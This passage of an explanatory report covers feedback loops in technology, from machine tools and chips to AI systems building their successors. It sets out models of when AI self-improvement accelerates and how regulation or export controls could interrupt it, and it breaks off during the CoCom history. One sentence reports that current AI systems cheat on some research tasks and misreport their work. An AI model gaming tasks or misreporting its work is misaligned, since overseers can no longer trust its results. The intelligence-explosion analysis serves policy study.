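# Can the feedback loops of technological development be interrupted? Regulating the design and manufacture of the next generation of machines and software

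## What is a feedback loop between generations of technology?

A feedback loop between generations of technology is a chain in which the output of one generation is used to make the next. Factories build machine tools with older machine tools. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on existing chips, and AI systems now write much of the code for the next AI systems. Interrupting the loop means cutting or weakening a link in this chain, so that gains in one generation no longer pass in full to the next. Governments have tried this with machinery. The technology news site The Decoder reported in 2026 that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, is pushing to make a verifiable, global pause in AI development possible.

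According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), most technologies arguably have feedback loops of this kind, and AI has had them for a long time. A loop does not have to speed up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the gains can shrink with each turn even as the loop continues.

The idea is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin among the Machines* (1863) that machines were evolving with human help, and in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he imagined a country that had destroyed its advanced machinery for fear of where that evolution would lead. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its modern form in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed people at all such work "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion"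 would follow (quoted in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025).

### Machine tools and chips

A machine tool is a power-driven machine, too big to carry by hand, that shapes metal, mostly by cutting it. Lathes, milling machines and grinders are examples. Kronenberg (1969), in *Trends in the Design of Metalworking Machinery and in Production Methods*, observed that every modern product is made with machine tools or with machinery that machine tools produced. This includes machine tools themselves, so existing machine tools help make new ones, which forms a feedback loop.

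At the start of the eighteenth century metalworkers could not cut very precisely, and every nut and bolt was unique. The book chapter *Machines to Make Machines* dates the improvement to the 1770s, when John Wilkinson perfected tools that bored truly circular cylinders, and to the years from 1790 to 1820, when Henry Maudslay and his former employee Richard Roberts developed machines for turning and planing metal. Maudslay is best known for combining the slide rest, a carriage that holds the cutting tool and guides it along the work, with a lead screw, a threaded rod that drives the carriage at a set rate. According to a history of tool building reproduced by Today in Science History, almost every machine tool used some form of the device. A lathe with an accurate lead screw cuts accurate screws, and one of those can become the lead screw of the next lathe.

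American industry left better records of how the loop ran. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, noted that toolmakers and their customers influenced each other. The Colt revolver's working parts are arranged around a centre, and the machines that made it apparently had the same layout. Car makers demanded stronger and more automatic machine tools, and their cars contained many mechanisms that toolmakers could borrow for their next designs. Improving one part sometimes exposed a weakness in another. At the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company, the cutters failed long before the machines reached full power, so the company redesigned the cutters.

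Much of the loop ran inside one Rhode Island firm, Brown and Sharpe. In the late 1850s it took on a contract to mass-produce sewing machines and needed better tools to do so. During the Civil War Frederick Howe, who ran a rifle armory, noticed that workers still made twist drills by hand and asked Joseph Brown to mechanise the job. Brown responded with the universal milling machine, a machine tool that could make, among other things, the drills that machine shops use. Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, found that the company both used and sold each of Brown's major inventions. These date from roughly the Civil War to the mid-1870s, so one pass through this loop took years.

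Much of what Brown and Sharpe learned left with its employees. Thomson identified 106 prominent employees, of whom almost 70 per cent moved to other firms, and 38 per cent of those who left founded new ones. The group took out 872 patents after joining Brown and Sharpe, and the company used about a fifth of them. A rule restricting access to the company's machines would not have stopped employees from taking their knowledge elsewhere.

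American firms used virtually no machine tools in 1820, but by 1930 the metalworking industries had about 1,050,000. Patents on metalworking lathes rose broadly in step with the spread of machinery, from less than one a year in the decade after 1836 to more than ninety a year around 1920. We would expect this pattern if using machines taught people to invent better ones, though Thomson warns that the correlation cannot prove it.

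Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applied Rosenberg's analysis to computing and emphasized the pool of knowledge that builds up in a competitive supplier industry. In the chip loop, an architect starts from an aim, such as lower energy use, builds a model of a candidate design, runs it in a simulator, studies the result and revises. After many rounds, the surviving designs go on to implementation and verification, the checking that must be done before manufacture. All of this software runs on computers, so faster chips let a design team try more candidates for the next generation of chips.

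For years Intel ran its own version of this loop, known as tick-tock. In a "tick", it moved a known design to a new manufacturing process; in a "tock", it put a new design on a process its engineers already understood. This let the company avoid changing the design and the process at the same time. When new processes began to take longer, Intel added a stage in which it refined products on the existing process. *Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* (2026), a textbook chapter on chip design, draws on this history to argue that the bottleneck is now trustworthy checking. Proposing a design takes much less work than rejecting a bad one, so a tool that only proposes more designs does little to speed up development.

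### The loops in AI

Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three loops in AI. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and training methods that developers use to make better AI systems. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which leads to better chips for training better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which make more chips.

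Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for data and compute (the hardware and amount of calculation used to develop AI), and these make AI more capable again. The same reasoning applies to a whole economy or a single company, and they consider the effect already obvious at the company level.

The loops run at very different speeds. The durations below for software and chips are Forethought's rough estimates, and the entry for the economic loop follows Cunningham and colleagues.

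| Loop | What holds up each turn | Length of a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About three months, and less for refinements to a model that already exists |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories, then producing a stock of chips | Many months |
| Chip production | Building new factories | Years |
| Economic | Earning revenue, then turning it into compute and data | Slower than the software loop |

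Software feedback loops are the fastest because they don't require building anything physical. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The improved system must first be trained, however, which can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of that delay by repeatedly refining the same model after its main training, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far this can go. Forethought adds that all of these delays might shrink as AI speeds up the work behind them.

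The software loop is also the most likely to be the first to run without people, because AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate training data from them. According to Forethought, chip research is harder to automate because much of the skill passes from master to apprentice in firms outside the AI industry, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

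A better lathe helped a machinist build the next lathe, but the machinist still had to think of it. Chan and colleagues argue that the software loop may differ because AI systems replace people on more and more research tasks, so each advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one.

### How much of the work AI already does

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI says more generally that people use AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and that AI agents that run code help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says AI is present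 in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task".

Each company reports on itself and uses a different measure. A share of code measures text, while a share of supervised work measures tasks and depends on what the company counts as a task and as supervision. The OpenAI and Google statements describe how widely staff use AI but contain no percentages, so nobody can rank the three companies on this evidence. Chan and colleagues are not outside auditors either, since they include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, though they do call the companies' voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven.

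The amount of code written is a poor measure of progress. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that the real gain in productivity is unclear. The increase could include a good deal of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer to know what share of technical advances AI produces, and they ask the companies to publish that figure.

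In 2023, the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take human experts a few seconds. They can now complete tasks that take experts hours to days. But they also cheat on some tasks and misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. People still do part of the work in this loop, but their share is shrinking.

### Four aims, and the links a rule could touch

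Someone who wants to interrupt a loop may have any of four aims, and a measure that achieves one can fail completely at another.

Stopping a loop means preventing gains from passing from one generation to the next. A ban on using any AI system to develop its successor would attempt this. Slowing a loop means making each turn take longer or pass on smaller gains. Requiring three months of testing before a new model may start work on the next would roughly double Forethought's estimate of the length of a turn, provided the developer could not use the old model to get ahead in the meantime.

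Keeping a human step means that a person must do or decide something in each cycle of the loop, such as approving the next training run. This may add little delay, since a signature takes a minute, and may preserve little control if the person signing no longer understands what the system has done. A human step can be kept even when the technology no longer requires one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the point at which AI could match researchers at equal cost from the point at which companies actually replace them, and observe that regulation could maintain a gap between the two.

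Confining a loop means letting some actors run it and keeping others out. Export controls, which are legal bans or licence requirements on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad, usually have this purpose. They may not change the loop's pace among the actors still allowed to run it.

Whatever its aim, a rule has to act on a particular link in the loop. It is useful to distinguish seven links: people, knowledge, design software, manufacturing equipment, compute, money and permission to deploy.

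People and knowledge overlap, as the careers of Brown and Sharpe's employees show. A government can restrict where engineers work or what they publish, but a skill that passes from master to apprentice is hard to cover in a regulation. Such a skill is also hard for an AI system to learn, which is one reason chip research may take longer to automate. Design software and manufacturing equipment are easier to identify, because a simulator has a vendor, and a lathe or a chip-making machine has a factory, an owner and a shipping address.

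Compute is physical too. AI developers use it to train models, run experiments, and run the AI systems that do research, and the effect of a rule on compute would depend on which of these uses it covered. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments used the other 90. A rule that counted only final runs would miss most of that compute. Money pays for both researchers and chips, and a tax or limit on investment would act directly on the economic loop.

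Governments commonly regulate products at deployment, so a company may build what it likes but needs approval to sell it. In the software loop, that approval may come after a model has already spent months helping to build its successor. Chan and colleagues note that companies first use the relevant AI systems internally, and that they could automate a substantial part of their research without anyone outside seeing it. A deployment rule would therefore affect this part of the loop only if it covered use inside the company.

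## When does a loop speed itself up, and what does cutting one link do?

A rule that weakens one link can stop a loop from speeding up, slow it a little or make almost no difference, depending on how strong the other links are. Economists measure the strength of a link as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers make 0.6 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.6.

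Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to work out when AI progress would keep speeding up without extra staff or compute. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Better algorithms make models more capable, and those models help find better algorithms. They calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its links. If several loops lead back to the same starting point, they add the loops' strengths. Acceleration sustains itself when the total is more than 1.

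The threshold is 1 because a technology that is 1 per cent better needs 1 per cent more improvement each year to keep growing at the same percentage rate. A total of exactly 1 therefore gives steady exponential growth. The growth rate rises if the total is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, in which case progress fades unless someone adds staff or compute.

### What happens when a regulator cuts a link

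A hypothetical AI developer has two feedback loops. In the direct loop, which has a strength of 0.3, existing algorithms help people find new ones. In the other, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models speed up research. If each of these two links has an elasticity of 0.9, the second loop has a strength of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The total is 1.11, which is above 1, so progress speeds up by itself. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 8 per cent.

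A regulator now halves one of the 0.9 links, perhaps by limiting the research tasks that the developer may give its models. The two-link loop falls to 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, and the total falls to 0.705. The developer still makes progress, but each doubling of efficiency now lowers the growth rate by about 18 per cent.

Halving either link gives the same product, so the regulator can choose whichever is easier to inspect. A much smaller cut would have been enough, since weakening one link by 14 per cent brings the product down to 1. If the product had started at 2, the regulator would have had to halve one link to get the same result.

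Suppose the developer then uses its better algorithms to run many more copies of a weaker model that the rule does not cover, which adds a loop worth 0.35. The total rises to 1.055 and progress accelerates again, though more gently than at first. An inspector would find the developer in full compliance, because the link that the rule covers is still half as strong as it was before the rule, but the rule has failed to prevent acceleration. Cutting a link works only if no other route makes up for the lost gain.

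### Why most technologies stay below 1

In most industries nobody needs to cut anything, because research gets harder as it goes on. The economist Charles Jones built this into a model of growth in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the two effects behind it. The "fishing-out effect" is that later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. The "stepping-on-toes effect" is that twice as many researchers working at the same time make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. In Jones's model:

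yearly improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work (stepping on toes), and β, which is above 0, accounts for new ideas getting harder to find (fishing out). The direct loop from existing technology to new technology has a strength of 1 − β, which is less than 1, so with a fixed number of researchers the growth rate of technology must fall. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population had too.

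The evidence from industry fits this. Bloom and colleagues (2020), whose results Cunningham and colleagues cite, studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found elasticities well below 1, meaning that steady progress required ever more research effort. A government could slow such a technology without interrupting the loop by restricting researchers and funding, since progress depends on growth in both.

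AI could change this because AI systems can do the research themselves. If they do all of it, research labour L equals the developer's compute multiplied by A, the efficiency with which its algorithms use that compute. Putting this into Jones's formula raises the exponent on A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 1.1. This is the addition rule again, with the direct loop contributing 0.5 and the loop through AI researchers adding 0.6. In general, the exponent exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

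AI does not yet do all of the research, and Cunningham and colleagues list several things that could hold back the loop in which AI systems do research that improves AI: tasks that still need people, compute for experiments, compute to run the AI systems, and good data. The harder a scarce input is to replace, the less a more capable model adds without more of that input. A regulator could try to keep one of these inputs scarce, although researchers disagree about how much software progress depends on more compute.

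### How close AI is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate for AI by multiplying three quantities: the return to research, the effect of more efficient algorithms on capability, and the effect of more capable models on research effort. The loop speeds itself up only if the product exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from past growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that if algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them, this suggests that the returns to extra research outweigh the growing difficulty of innovation. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores AI models' overall capability.

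They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining link, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to speed itself up. The threshold is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by about 15 per cent.

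They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

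The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is too small to rely on. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. With the other assumptions unchanged, the threshold would be about 42 per cent at the lower rate and about 7 per cent at the higher. If the threshold were 7 per cent, an estimate of 9 per cent would mean self-sustaining acceleration had already begun.

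Other errors probably make the 9 per cent too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. Research also needs compute, so speeding up staff raises research output by less than it raises staff output. But 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, so the latest models may add more per point than the average.

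Another way to estimate the missing quantity is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same model. Existing estimates put that number between 0.15 and 0.3, though they combine two separate studies and are out of date. At 0.3, a company would reach the threshold by spending about half of its research budget on running AI researchers. At 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. The companies do not publish this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

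If the total is still below 1, AI depends on outside inputs, as agriculture and semiconductors do. Freezing staff and compute would then make progress fade, even if nobody interfered with the loop itself. If the total is above 1, the same freeze would not stop the acceleration.

### Slowing the work, reviewing it or lengthening the cycle

Elasticities show whether a loop accelerates, but they leave out how long each turn takes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to a model of a single AI developer. The model has a reproduction number, R, which works much like the one for infectious diseases:

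R = closure × gain ÷ hardening

Gain is how strongly a more capable AI would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. Closure is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and integration and reaches the next system. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder. With a gain of 6, a closure of 0.5 and a hardening of 2, R is 1.5, and a small improvement leads to larger ones. If closure falls to 0.3, R falls to 0.9 and the effect of each improvement dies away.

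The condition is close to the one Cunningham and colleagues derived. In the earlier AI developer example, hardening corresponds to 1 minus the direct loop, or 0.7. Dividing 0.81 by 0.7 gives an R of about 1.16.

In Burtsev's basic model, a rule that slows the work, such as a cap on research staff or spending, does not change R. More money or staff brings improvements sooner, but researchers also reach the harder problems sooner, and the two effects cancel out. A company with an R of 1.5 that loses half its staff still has an R of 1.5, but it progresses more slowly. Burtsev notes that extra compute can change R if it strengthens the gain or lets more of the gain through, so a cap on compute may do more than a cap on salaries.

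Requiring review can lower R if it stops some gains from reaching the next system. With a gain of 6 and a hardening of 2, closure has to stay below one third. If the gain rose to 15, closure would have to stay below about 0.13, so a review process strict enough one year could be too weak the next. According to Burtsev, closure can be high even when people do much of the work, as long as they evaluate and integrate AI contributions efficiently. A reviewer who approves everything after a month adds a month to the cycle but doesn't lower closure.

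A rule that lengthens the cycle, such as a mandatory waiting period before a new model may work on its successor, also leaves R unchanged but limits how fast gains build up. When research is very fast, the growth rate of a small gain approaches the natural logarithm of R divided by the delay. With an R of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, this is about 0.81 a year. Doubling the delay to a year halves the rate to about 0.41, because the loop then multiplies the gain by 1.5 once a year instead of twice.

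When research is slow, the waiting period matters much less. Solving Burtsev's equation with an R of 1.5 and a hardening of 2 gives these growth rates:

| Speed of research | Delay of half a year | Delay of one year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting speed in Burtsev's scenarios | 0.039 a year | 0.037 a year |
| Ten times that speed | 0.26 a year | 0.20 a year |
| Limit for very fast research | 0.81 a year | 0.41 a year |

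At the starting speed, doubling the delay would make almost no difference to the growth rate, while halving the speed of the work would roughly halve it. At the fast limit the reverse is true, because the company spends nearly all of each cycle waiting for the improved system. A cap on staff or spending would therefore slow growth more than a waiting period early on, but less once AI had made research very fast.

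### Money as another route

A developer can get around a rule on research through the economic loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include this loop, and acceleration then depends on the sum of three channels. The first is the software loop. In the second, revenue buys compute and data for training, which raise capability without better algorithms. In the third, revenue buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms.

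This changes which link is better to cut. In the software loop alone, halving either link had the same effect. But the link from better algorithms to more capable models is also part of the third channel, so weakening it weakens both channels, while weakening the link from capable models to research affects only the software loop. Neither cut affects the second channel, in which a developer sells its models and buys more compute with the proceeds. Even a complete ban on using AI for AI research would leave that channel open, though it is slower because earning the money and building the data centres take time.

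Data centre construction is also easier for outsiders to see, and people can object to it without knowing anything about algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The companies still fund their spending largely from investors rather than revenue, so a rule that made investors expect lower profits could reduce spending before it reduced sales.

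In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the whole economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes "explosive", meaning faster than exponential, when the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, a point at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

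The six years depend on the assumption that software research becomes fully automated, but a literal singularity would also require the turns of the loop to become shorter without limit. Ord argues that models of this kind usually treat improvement as continuous, when real improvements arrive in separate turns. A technology would need infinitely many turns to reach infinity in a finite time. Ord cites an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers design faster computers. The first doubling of speed might take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so that infinitely many doublings would take only four years. If no turn can take less than some minimum time, there is no singularity, however large the gain from each turn.

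A legal minimum of three months per turn would therefore rule out a singularity in this strict sense. It would still allow four turns a year, and if each turn doubled a system's capability, capability would grow 16-fold every year. Ord thinks loops probably have a natural minimum time per turn anyway, which would make a long period of very fast growth the more likely danger.

### Fast below the threshold, and finite above it

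AI has not needed self-sustaining acceleration to progress quickly. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the combined effect would be like having 12 to 15 times as much compute each year. Most of this growth came from inputs from outside the loop.

Burtsev's scenarios show how much a loop below the threshold can still contribute. They give the time until AI reaches two illustrative levels: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning substantially better performance than AGI. Without any feedback from AI to research, AGI takes 24 years, which Burtsev chose to match expert surveys. The highest values of R in the table follow from his formula.

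| Scenario | Gain | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the smooth scenario R never comes near 1, yet ASI arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the next scenario R rises only slightly above 1 and drops back before AGI, but the wait for AGI is almost halved. A government that kept R just below 1 might therefore still face very rapid change. A government that waited for an obvious takeoff before acting could miss the point when R passes 1, because Burtsev finds that a loop just above 1 looks like ordinary progress at first.

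A loop above the threshold can also die out. In the temporary takeoff, R starts at 1.5, rises to about 2.1 as more of the gain gets through, and falls below 1 about two thirds of the way to the limit of the current research approach. By then the remaining problems are too hard for the gain to offset. A new scientific idea could move the limit outwards and start another burst.

Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a similar reason. AI may be good at improving some parts of model training and poor at others, and once it has improved the easy parts, the rest limit overall progress. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, software that already uses a chip at half of its possible efficiency can only get twice as good. METR tested this by asking AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their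 results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than the returns to human labour. METR tested only one task and based its curve for the agents on a single run.

A moratorium delays a burst of this kind but does not weaken it. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as capability advances, and time alone has no effect. If a company stopped all work for a year and then resumed under the same conditions, R would be the same as on the day it stopped. The year might still be valuable for other reasons, such as developing safety measures or a better review process.

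Whether progress is accelerating can depend on how people measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose improvement looks roughly linear on Elo, the rating scale for players. Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A monthly speed limit on capability, which Ord mentions as one possible restriction, would have to specify the scale, because the same progress could break the limit on one scale and comply on another. Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring efficiency in compute saved. But efficiency could accelerate in tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while abilities that matter to the wider economy improve at an ordinary pace.

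The most serious weakness of these models is that hardly anyone has measured their inputs. Burtsev says direct estimates do not yet determine the gain, the growth of closure or the hardening, and presents the scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ord proposes that governments might require leading companies to report how long each turn of the loop takes, especially for initial training and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. Companies could report these figures without revealing how their algorithms work, and a regulator would need them before and after cutting a link to tell whether another route had replaced it.

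## Can a country keep the machines that make machines to itself?

A government that wants to keep a technological feedback loop within its borders can try to stop the necessary machines, designs and skilled people from going abroad. Britain did this with textile machinery until 1843. The United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and since 2019 the United States has restricted exports to China's chip industry. Britain's ban ended up doing little more than raising the price foreign buyers paid. The Cold War controls were widely evaded but probably helped to preserve a lead of a few years. The controls on China have left its chipmakers with inferior equipment and given them a strong reason to build their own.

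### Britain's textile machines

In the 1690s Parliament banned the export of the frames that knitted silk stockings. The act called the trade a "mystery", an old word for a craft. In 1843 the minister William Gladstone told the House of Commons that earlier legislators had thought of machine making as a secret Britain could keep if it took precautions, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

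Parliament added one trade after another over the next century. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists eight textile statutes between 1695 and 1786, and laws covering equipment for metalworking, papermaking, glass, pottery and leather. The early laws were mainly about people. There were few reliable technical books, so the best way to steal an invention was to bribe a skilled worker, according to a history published by Grove Atlantic. The French government did this for decades through John Holker, a Manchester-born exile who collected tools and samples and enticed English workers to France. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, Parliament responded with further bans on exporting machines and restrictions on where skilled workers could travel.

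The most famous person to break these laws was Samuel Slater, who had learned at Jedediah Strutt's mill in Derbyshire how cotton-spinning machinery worked. The National Park Service's *Samuel Slater* recounts that he left for the United States at 21, disguised as a farmer. American states and societies were offering bounties to people with his skills. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown already had a spinning frame, built under the direction of two Scotsmen who had seen Richard Arkwright's system but had never run a mill. It worked poorly, according to City Journal. Attempts to buy or smuggle English models had also failed, Infoplease notes, so Slater rebuilt the machines from memory. Lehigh University's *Samuel Slater* adds that skilled local artisans helped him, and that in 1793 he and his backers opened the first successful American cotton mill.

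Brown's frame came without tacit knowledge, the economists' term for skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* finds that foreign firms often still needed experienced British engineers after buying British machines or obtaining the designs. One of these engineers was William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic who began building wool-spinning machinery at Verviers, in what is now Belgium, around 1799. His family's firm became one of the largest machine makers on the Continent.

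The United States got its first successful water-powered mill 22 years after Arkwright opened his first in 1771. The law caused only part of that delay. Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, found that market forces and technical constraints also determined when the technology arrived.

Enforcement was weak. In 1817 a British emigrant named Samuel Mearbeck wrote home from Boston that American customs officers had asked how he got his cutlery tools out of England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a quotation from a satirical poem that blames whoever imposes an oath, and they laughed. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research, notes that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. A British consul in Philadelphia tracked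 lawbreakers energetically, but the government had few others like him.

### Licences, smugglers and repeal

In 1824 Parliament let skilled workers emigrate but kept the ban on exporting many machines. A mechanic could now legally move to Belgium and build a machine that he could not legally ship there from Britain. For the next 19 years the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for commerce, decided which exceptions to allow.

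Mark Philips, a member of Parliament for Manchester, described the export rules in a speech recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of Machinery*. Anyone could export steam engines and most tools. Exporters needed a licence for machines that prepared cotton, flax, silk or wool for spinning, and could not legally export machines for the later stages.

This left foreigners free to buy machine tools, the most important link in the loop, and use them to build the spinning machines that Britain would not sell them. Each year they bought enough machine tools to equip about eight or ten of Britain's largest machine works. Philips pointed out that some of these tools did the work of many hand tools, and that a workshop using them no longer had to wait for mechanics to finish long apprenticeships. Some of the tacit knowledge that Slater had carried in his head was now built into a machine that anyone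 could order.

Smugglers supplied the rest. According to a machine makers' pamphlet that Philips quoted, smugglers charged 40 to 50 per cent of the value of bulky machines, 10 to 25 per cent for small ones and about 25 per cent for the contents of a whole cotton mill. One exporter boasted of sending out 500 cutters for finishing woollen cloth under the label "chaff cutters". When the Board of Trade refused another exporter a licence for a machine, he told officials it would leave the country within 24 hours anyway.

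Customs officers could seldom stop the smuggling. Smugglers sent machines out in pieces, so officers seized parts that were worthless without the rest. The owners could then buy the parts back for a nominal sum and export them again. Gladstone, who ran the Board of Trade by 1843, called the law "nugatory", or without practical effect.

He also calculated how much the ban still raised the price of machines for foreign manufacturers. When they depended on smugglers, they paid about 50 per cent more than their British rivals. Now that they had their own machine makers, they paid 20 to 30 per cent more. If Parliament lifted the ban, transport would add 10 per cent to the British price and foreign import duties another 10 to 15, so buyers would save only 5 to 10 per cent. Opponents of repeal had estimated that machinery made up no more than 5 per cent of the value of finished goods. On these figures,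 lifting the ban would make foreign cloth 0.25 to 0.5 per cent cheaper.

Gladstone and the machine makers both wanted the ban repealed, so they had a reason to make it look useless. Their own figures suggest it had some effect, since a 25 per cent premium on a cotton mill is substantial. Still, some of the manufacturers it protected did not think they needed it. The Spectator's *Export of Machinery* reported in 1841 that Thomas Ashton, a leading cotton manufacturer, had told a parliamentary inquiry he did not fear foreign competition if the ban was lifted.

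The ban did not keep machines from foreign manufacturers, and by sending some of them to Belgian suppliers it helped create the competition it was supposed to prevent. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although 1838 was an unusually speculative year. An Italian buyer told Gladstone that he had wanted English machines for Sardinia but had ordered from Belgium because of the ban. By contrast, when Britain relaxed its controls on cotton machinery, manufacturers in Zurich stopped making their own because they could not compete with Lancashire.

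Parliament repealed the prohibition in 1843 as part of a customs bill. According to Hansard, the bill's sponsor told the House of Lords that prohibition was "literally impracticable and impossible", whatever anyone thought of the principle. Jeremy similarly concludes from the Board of Trade's records that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials responsible.

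### CoCom and the milling machines

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) gave the Western allies a common list of restricted exports, which Britain had lacked. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met regularly in Paris to decide which technologies with military uses to withhold from the Soviet bloc. The list included metalworking machinery, computers and telecommunications equipment. CoCom was based on an informal agreement, and each government enforced the list itself.

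*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares CoCom with today's controls on China, describes how American officials changed what they tried to control in the 1970s. They had concentrated on finished products such as computers and trucks. The Bucy Report of 1976 argued that they should control the knowledge needed to design and manufacture such products, because it let a country make them itself. Officials then began, in effect, to target the feedback loop, but this kind of knowledge has both civilian and military uses, so the list of controlled technologies grew and became harder to defend. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

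CoCom also allowed its members to request exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s they obtained thousands a year. Under one of these, the American company Bryant Grinder sold the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped improve Soviet missile guidance. The Soviet Union also stole technology it could not buy. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were assigned to acquire foreign technology. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 per cent of the Soviet Union's militarily significant Western technology.

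The best-known violation of CoCom's rules involved machine tools for cutting submarine propellers. A propeller makes less noise if its curved blades are smoother and more accurate. To cut them well, a milling machine has to move the tool or the metal in several independent directions, called axes, at once. CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more axes to the Soviet bloc.

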